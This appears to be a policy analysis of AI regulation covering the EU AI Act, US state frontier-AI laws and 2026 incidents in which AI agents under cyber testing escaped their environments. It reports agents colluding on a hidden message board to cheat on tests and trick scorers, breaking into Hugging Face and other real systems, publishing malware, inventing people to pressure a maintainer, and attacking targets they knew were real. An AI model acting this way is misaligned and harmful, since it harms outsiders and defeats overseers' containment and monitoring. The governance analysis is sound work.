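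More than 120 civil-society groups opposed the package as a retreat from fundamental rights. Job applicants, borrowers and suspects would go without the Act's protection for longer, and companies that had prepared on time would gain nothing from it. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so the delay gives companies 16 more months to sell systems that may never have to comply.

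The shortage of standards was a good reason for some delay, but it didn't require fixed dates. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Commission first proposed making the delay depend on whether standards were ready. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but if the standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for another postponement.

Legislators did not delay the duties for models, so most of the loosening concerned harms that people can notice and courts can partly remedy, with critical infrastructure the main exception. The same law tightened the Act by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of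 up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Earlier that year, such images appeared on X and the Commission opened an investigation into X's AI tool Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A new ban after a scandal fits Crawford's ratchet, though the delay in the same law does not.

### Does an AI break-in count as a serious incident?

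The AI Act is broad but may still miss important events. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay, but the Institute for Law & AI found it surprisingly hard to show that this event qualified.

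The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Nobody was physically hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face. The company doesn't count as critical infrastructure in EU law, and no serious breach of fundamental rights is publicly known. That leaves harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects, so the definition, read literally, excludes the break-in.

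The Commission's guidelines are broader and include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. So does the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can follow to show compliance, which OpenAI has signed. These breaches evidently include attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, such as the theft of its weights, because the guidelines also mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The Institute argues that the reporting duty exists to inform the regulator of growing dangers, and that EU courts interpret a provision according to its purpose.

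Another difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the damage. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Because a model need only contribute indirectly to an incident, the Institute thinks Sol probably brought this one within the Act, and that a useful report would then have to describe the internal model as well. An incident that involved only internal models might not have to be reported at all.

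The Institute's reading is sensible, but it may be too uncertain to support a fine. Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, and a company could reasonably object to being fined for not reporting something that the Act's own definition seems to leave out. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

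The Institute wants the Commission to make clear that attacks by models count, as do near misses that reveal a greater systemic risk. It also suggests protecting companies that report, as aviation does for pilots. Wider reporting would be a fairly small burden on companies, but it could overwhelm the AI Office with minor cases. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, says the Commission's existing form already asks for the chain of events, the harm and a root cause analysis. A much shorter form would therefore make sense for near misses.

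### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion.

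The AI Office is small for this work. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The FAA had about 45 people to oversee Boeing alone, and they missed MCAS. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

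The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. It was pursuing copyright and paperwork alongside critical risks, and it sent more companies requests about copyright than about critical risks.

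OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). On 6 November the Office sent more questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

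Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

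The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market, which some lawyers think covers these incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the AI Office won't apply the rules during testing, but they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that view, the law would govern a company's containment only after it had failed. Article 55 gives the Commission a stronger argument, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from development as well as release. If the courts accept that argument, the AI Office could examine a company's test environment before anything escapes; otherwise, legislators would have to narrow the exemption.

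## American state laws on catastrophic AI risk

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover only the gravest risks of AI and apply mostly to the companies that train the largest models. The EU's AI Act also covers hiring and credit software, which these laws leave out. The first attempt at such a law, California's Senate Bill 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

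### SB 1047 and the veto

The bill, whose text is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of one.

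The bill counted mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon as a critical harm. It also counted mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human supervision in a way that would be a crime for a person. It then added other grave harms of comparable severity, which made the boundary rather vague.

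Developers would have judged for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable, without needing officials to approve their models in advance. An outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum fines would have been $50 million and then $150 million.

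In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly to the threshold, which limited the bill to large models. He argued that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a risky setting and for applying strict standards even to basic functions.

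Newsom's point about small models is good, but covering them too would have burdened many more companies, and he also worried about holding back innovation. His point about risky settings is weaker. A model that writes recipes for one customer may help another break into a power station, and the developer often cannot know in advance how customers will use it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that nobody could enforce limits on how people use a system that its developer had built unsafely.

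### What later laws kept

Newsom convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and still doesn't take into account the setting in which people use a model. Newsom's veto message had mostly criticised SB 1047's coverage, but SB 53 mainly changed the duties. A California Legislature analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

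SB 53 dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the duty to take reasonable care, the shutdown requirement, and the rule that cloud companies check who is renting enough computing power to train a covered model. An earlier draft described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have required annual audits, starting in 2030 so that the young auditing industry had time to grow, but the final law doesn't require audits.

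Large developers must instead publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or in property damage of over $1 billion. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

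- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition is clearer than SB 1047's, but it leaves gaps. If a model commits a thousand separate frauds of $10 million each, the total damage is $10 billion, but no single incident comes near the limit. An attack on a power grid by a model that hackers closely supervise also seems to fall outside the definition, because the model is acting under human oversight. SB 1047 covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack.

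New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also became milder. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The governor signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, earlier drafts included audits, whistleblower protections and higher fines. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines catastrophic risk as SB 53 does. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay its costs.

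Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, takes many of its duties from the other two laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It also brings back audits, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
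|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing, or of large adaptations of them | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million of yearly revenue | As in SB 53, for models developed or used in New York | Large frontier developers |
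| Which harms count | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage from listed causes, or comparable harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident | As in SB 53 | Modelled on the California and New York laws |
| Main duties | Protocol, shutdown ability, no release at unreasonable risk, yearly audit, incident reports in 72 hours | Published framework, report on each model, incident reports in 15 days | Much the same, plus registration, fees and incident reports in 72 hours | Framework and yearly audit |
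| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | A separate maximum for repeat violations |

California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting channel for employees and monthly updates to the person who reported, so the audits in the Illinois law are the more important difference between the two. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) nevertheless presents the Illinois reporting channel and updates as an advance on California.

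### Whom the thresholds catch

Which companies a law covers depends heavily on its thresholds. The first of three hypothetical companies is a large laboratory with $20 billion in revenue that spends $500 million training a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. SB 1047 would have covered this laboratory, and all three enacted laws apply to it. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* predicts that the New York law will affect only a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

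A small firm could find a more efficient method and match last year's best model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If last year's best model could help someone make a biological weapon, the new one probably could too. Yet the firm would fall below the thresholds in SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act and be too small for Illinois's audits, so only the EU's lower threshold would cover it.

Suppose a company downloads a model that another developer trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, then spends $40 million and 4 × 10²⁵ operations making it better at finding software flaws. SB 1047 would have treated this company as a developer because its retraining cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 and the RAISE Act seem to leave it out because they define a frontier developer by the computing that the company itself has used or intends to use.

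New York lawmakers had tried to deal with part of this problem. The RAISE Act as first signed also covered models trained to imitate a larger model's abilities, if their computing costs exceeded $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended law has no such category.

The revenue test creates another gap that is harder to defend. A start-up that spends $1 billion of its investors' money on training a huge model may have no revenue yet. Under SB 53 it must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The law's fines for missing or false reports apply only to large developers, so the start-up's few duties have little force. Sparing small firms makes sense when they can't afford the paperwork, but a start-up with $1 billion to spend on training can afford it.

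Legislators knew that SB 53's thresholds were imperfect, and acknowledged in its preamble that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the computing threshold by regulation. That is quicker, but it would also have let officials extend the law to many more companies without a legislative vote.

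### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes that laws largely stop relying on measurements of models and apply instead to any company whose yearly spending on AI research, or on computing, exceeds a set amount. The law would then cover all of the company's conduct, including how it protects secret methods and whether employees could sabotage its safety systems.

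Their main evidence against computing thresholds is OpenAI's o1, which came out in September 2024, the month of the veto. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, and it did much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many leading models at these tasks, and training it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such models do better still when they get more computing time to answer a question, and a threshold for training doesn't count that computing.

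The computing used to train a model is also getting harder to define. Developers use one model to write practice material for another, and it is unclear whether that computing counts towards the second model's total. Training runs crash and restart from an earlier point, so some of the computing happens twice. If a model keeps learning after release, its training never ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could answer all these questions, but different states might answer them differently. They also think companies could arrange their training to stay just below the legal threshold.

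A spending threshold would cover a rich start-up whether its money came from investors or customers. It would still miss a small, efficient firm, as would any other measure of company size. Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more and that only five to ten American firms make them. That is a good reason to start with those firms, but it gets weaker as methods improve and as companies publish powerful models for others to adapt. A spending threshold may also cover companies that spend heavily on harmless systems, such as software for choosing advertisements, unless the law defines AI research narrowly.

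SB 53 and the RAISE Act already combine regulation based on the company with regulation based on its models, since a company counts as a large developer only if it meets both a revenue threshold and a computing threshold. A company must still work out how much computing it used, and it escapes the main duties if it falls below either threshold. A better combination would cover every company above a spending threshold, whatever the size of its models, and let an expert body add a smaller company when tests show that its model is dangerous. The European Commission has a similar power to designate models below the EU's threshold.

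### Do light rules work?

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Neel Guha and colleagues, examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as tools for regulating AI. It warns that lawmakers often choose a tool that doesn't match the harm they want to prevent. All four also need things that are scarce, including agreed measures of whether an AI system is safe and an agency able to enforce the rules.

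SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. It makes voluntary promises binding, since a company that breaks its own framework can face a fine. But the law sets no minimum for what the framework must promise. A company that commits to a precise test before every release takes a legal risk that a company with a vague framework avoids, so the law may encourage vagueness. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, which gives critics something specific to challenge. The fines put little pressure on a large company, since $1 million is less than half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

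New York's registration gives the state a list of companies, their main owners and emergency contacts. This is inexpensive and useful, but it doesn't show whether a model is safe. The fees could pay for expert staff, but they also make the office depend on the companies' money, as the FDA does. Unlike the FDA, New York sets the charge itself and doesn't have to negotiate performance targets in return.

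None of these states requires a licence that depends on a model's safety. A licensing office could stop a dangerous model before release, but it would need agreed safety tests, which Guha and colleagues find are lacking. Without them, officials would probably have to guess, or ask for more paperwork. SB 1047 avoided this problem by letting the developer decide, but the developer had its own reasons to favour release.

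Illinois's audits could reveal whether companies do what they have promised. The law has rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing their reports. But if a company's framework is weak, an auditor may still truthfully report that the company complied with it. The federal office that oversaw research ethics boards had a similar problem. It audited procedures and learned little about whether the boards protected anyone.

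SB 53's first year offers little evidence on whether such laws make AI safer. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. The office does not have to produce annual summaries, which will omit company names, until January 2027, so the public had no official count of incidents in 2026. Future counts will be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that companies were careful, that they failed to report incidents, or that the law's definition of an incident left out the events that mattered.

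SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers death or injury from stolen model weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. The break-in would count only if the models had deceived OpenAI outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 1047's definition fitted such events much better. It included any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm because a model acted without a user's request or because important controls failed. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, but SB 53 requires AI companies to report hardly any.

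### One national law or many state laws

State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*. A company that operates nationally may have to follow dozens of these laws, and large companies can more easily afford the lawyers. In *AI at a Crossroads*, his testimony to Congress, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute asked for a clear national framework to stop states from importing European-style regulation. R Street also lists the RAISE Act among ten bad state policies on AI.

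This argument is much stronger for AI laws in general than for the laws on catastrophic risk. Most of the 150 deal with matters such as faked images or biased hiring software. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that New York deliberately matched its rules to California's. The two states share their main definitions, and their incident forms require the same four items. A company that reports to both within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Both laws also allow the state to accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule.

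Future differences between state laws are a more serious worry. California began with disclosure, New York added registration and a shorter deadline, and Illinois added audits, all within about ten months. If ten more states each add a requirement, companies will have to follow the strictest version of every rule, even if no legislature would have chosen the whole set. This would be another ratchet, though governors have so far resisted it. California's and New York's laws both ended up weaker than the bills their legislatures first passed.

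Congress could settle the matter by preemption, passing a federal law that overrides state laws. Two attempts have failed, according to *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026). The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* quotes Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, who argued that states should not lose the power to protect children until Congress had passed its own protections. President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would override state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the plan still needs Congress.

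In *Patchwork or Consensus* and *New IFS Report on State AI Laws*, both written for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Jared Hayden finds that state laws mostly reflect a growing agreement among Americans about how to govern AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a similar convergence among state bills on frontier models, which increasingly require companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, so companies have good reason to apply these states' rules everywhere.

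Whether preemption would help depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal law with similar duties would save companies some duplicate work and cover the whole country, but one that only blocked the state laws would remove most of the binding American rules on catastrophic AI risk. If the three state laws together cost each of ten companies $5 million a year, the total would be $50 million a year. Valuing a life at $10 million, the laws would be worth that cost if they cut the annual chance of a disaster that kills a million people by one in 200,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody has shown that publishing frameworks achieves even that.

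By late 2026 Congress had not acted either way. The lawyer Jonathan Tam describes several bipartisan bills that would require audits, incident reports or tests before release, but none had become law, and the federal government was relying mainly on voluntary commitments. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also stops the state's cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

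## AI safety tests that harmed outsiders

Most rules for advanced AI depend on tests of what a model can do. To learn whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack, evaluators give it a practice target and usually switch off the filters that would make it refuse. The model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own using software tools. In 2026, agents in several of these tests attacked real computer systems. The testers included two leading AI companies, a contractor and a government institute.

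### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company didn't know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards when the models got onto the internet and into other organisations' systems.

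OpenAI allowed an outside investigation by two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their reasoning.

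They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. An agent that had decided its task had no legitimate solution started the board. Within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every task, and they spent the following days trying to make the results look honest. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The test also failed as a measurement, because a cheating agent's score doesn't show whether it could have done the task.

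Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to 7–13 July. But the agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies.

OpenAI's own report, published the same day, covers some of what the investigators could not. The company had missed several warning signs in the weeks before the attack, and its agents had also got into other outside systems (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company blamed a failure of alignment (the models did not act as their developer intended) as much as a failure of security. It has taken measures to stop agents from organising complex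 attacks by themselves, but METR and Redwood did not assess these measures.

### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. A spot check would almost certainly have missed the break-ins, which occurred in about one run in 23,500.

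All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several leading developers. The models had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional network. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed until Anthropic's review. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the internet access as unintentional.

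In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took passwords and other credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In each run it eventually recognised that the company was real, but this didn't make it stop. A newer model, Mythos 5, published malicious software in a public library of code. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 then got further into that company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

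Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the incidents, although the earliest dated from April.

Anthropic soon resumed the internal tests but paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks", WDEZ reports. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes one of the controls Anthropic added before resuming them. A monitoring system checks for agents that try to escape the test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet, and it can block an action before it happens, end the task and alert a person.

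On 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular, another incident occurred in one of Irregular's tests, this time involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testers, including how it handles requests for internet access and when a test must stop (CyberScoop). The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) lists Meta and Google among the other companies that have disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the Meta case involved its model Muse Spark and exposed weaknesses in test environments and access controls. When several developers rely on one contractor, a fault in its set-up can affect all their models, much as a single ethics board's mistake affects every hospital in a trial.

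### The British government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In late July it ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. AISI had given the agents internet access because they needed to download tools and a human attacker would have the same access.

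In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. It also sent harmful files to real people and left messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the challenge. Later agents found and used accounts it had left. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases the outcome depended on someone's vigilance.

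AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These are poor estimates of how often the models would do so in other settings, because some agents built on what earlier agents had left behind, and the set-up was unusual. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual network traffic. AISI then ended every run within an hour.

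AISI had warnings by 21 July, when OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack and AISI itself reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It concedes it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner. Regulatory capture doesn't seem to explain this, since no company had an obvious interest in AISI's agents attacking strangers. AISI was mainly measuring how criminals might use a model and overlooked what the model itself might do during the test.

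AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. It is also adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis on 23 October. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work up to a certain point and let it continue from there. In some versions the summary made clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked no less often. When researchers asked whether attacking would do harm, it often said yes and then attacked anyway. It sometimes mistook real targets for simulated ones but never the reverse, The Indian Express reports. A model that was merely confused should make some errors in both directions, so AISI suspects that its reasoning was biased towards finishing the task.

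Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, after which the original agent had gone on to attack. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari). The 83% therefore doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 would attack if it started the task from the beginning.

These results weaken Anthropic's July explanation of its own incidents. The company called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation. That explanation may be fair for the research model, which stopped. But if Mythos 5 attacks just as often when told that the target is real, a clearer prompt won't make it safe to test on an open network.

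### Realistic tests and sealed ones

The worst known harm came from tests that OpenAI and Anthropic meant to seal off from the internet. Better isolation would have prevented it without making the tests any less realistic than their designers intended. Only AISI had chosen realism over isolation, which puts outsiders at risk but may reveal behavior that a sealed test would miss.

AISI has since shown that a simulation can reveal much of the same behaviour. In September it tested GPT-6 Astra in an environment with a simulated internet, again with the developer's filters off. GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra still did so occasionally after AISI spelled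 out which parts of the environment it was allowed to attack. However, AISI knew what to look for because of earlier incidents, and it calls finding new kinds of failure an open problem.

The main limit of the September test is that a model may detect that its surroundings are simulated. It might then behave well because it detects signs of being watched, or attack freely because it treats the victims as fictional, so the true rate outside a simulation could be higher or lower than 29.2%.

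Simulated networks are also simpler than real ones. In a test AISI reported in December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over an imaginary company's well-defended network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network was small and had no real users and nobody responding to the attack. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier start than AISI had planned. The same sort of mistake had exposed outsiders in Irregular's tests, but here it only made the result less reliable.

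Stopping the tests protects outsiders but may expose the public to larger losses. Suppose a test has a 1% chance of doing $2 million of damage to outsiders, and a 0.1% chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise cause $1 billion of damage after release. Cancelling the test avoids an expected loss of $20,000 but gives up an expected benefit of $1 million. The tester should still spend $5,000 on monitoring if that would halve the expected damage to outsiders.

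A pause in testing like Anthropic's reduces safety only slightly if the company holds back its new models until the tests resume, though customers then wait longer. If it releases them without the missing tests, it is more likely to approve an unsafe model. Replacing external tests with internal ones partly helps, but it leaves the developer checking its own work.

### Rules for the testers

Containment is the most valuable safeguard because it works whatever the model believes about its situation. Anthropic and AISI have both strengthened their containment, but each decided for itself what was enough. On 16 October, three US agencies published voluntary practices for what they call control incidents, in which a highly capable agent significantly exceeds the limits of its task without being directed to. The practices are aimed mainly at training and evaluation, according to Eurasia Review's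 *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*.

Telling the victims takes little effort, and both Anthropic and AISI did it, though neither seems to have been following a fixed deadline. But testers can only report intrusions they know about, and some in Anthropic's tests went unreported for up to three months because nobody had read the transcripts closely enough. A duty to notify outsiders would therefore achieve little without a duty to monitor. The Eurasia Review article also recommends that testers report near misses in a common format that covers the agent's assignment, the limit it crossed, how the tester contained it and what the effects were. Other testers could then avoid repeating the same mistakes.

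Liability has made the least progress. The Hugging Face break-in raised the question of who should pay, but no special rule for AI evaluators seems to have followed. In the example above, making the tester pay for any damage would give it a $20,000 incentive to improve its containment. But the tester earns nothing from the $1 million benefit to the public, so a small contractor might run fewer tests or easier ones. It would be better to make the developer pay for most of the damage, since it profits from releasing the model and can afford insurance. The developer should then be able to recover the money from a careless contractor.

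Outside review has gone further, but only with the consent of the organisation under review. METR has done such work at OpenAI, Anthropic has said it was discussing a METR review of its own incidents, and AISI has said it intends to have one. METR wants future investigations to establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, and this could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR took no payment from OpenAI, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still needed the company's permission to see anything.

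A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to OpenAI's restrictions. The commenter wanted AI companies to give neutral investigators the kind of access the NTSB has after a plane crash, and wanted the law to compel them to do so if an incident is severe enough. Such investigators could have traced the Hugging Face case back to May. But if the law measured severity by the damage done, it would not have covered AISI's July runs, which caused no known harm and led to some of the clearest evidence about why a model attacks outsiders.

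## Private verification bodies licensed by the state

Outside checkers such as METR can usually examine an AI company only with its permission. Several proposals would change this by having governments license private organisations to check AI companies. Depending on the proposal, developers would have to hire one of these organisations or would gain legal protection if they did.

### Regulatory markets

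*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets out the best-known proposal, first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield works at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the proposal would regulate. They argue that legislatures can't turn goals such as fairness into technical requirements fast enough and so leave the job to industry standards bodies. One international standard for AI, for example, requires a business to choose its own objectives and document how it pursues them. Voters have no control over these bodies and may never see their standards, fourteen of which cost Hadfield and Clark about $2,500 to read.

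In a regulatory market, the government decides what private regulators must achieve, and the private regulators work out how. The fullest example concerns keeping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons:

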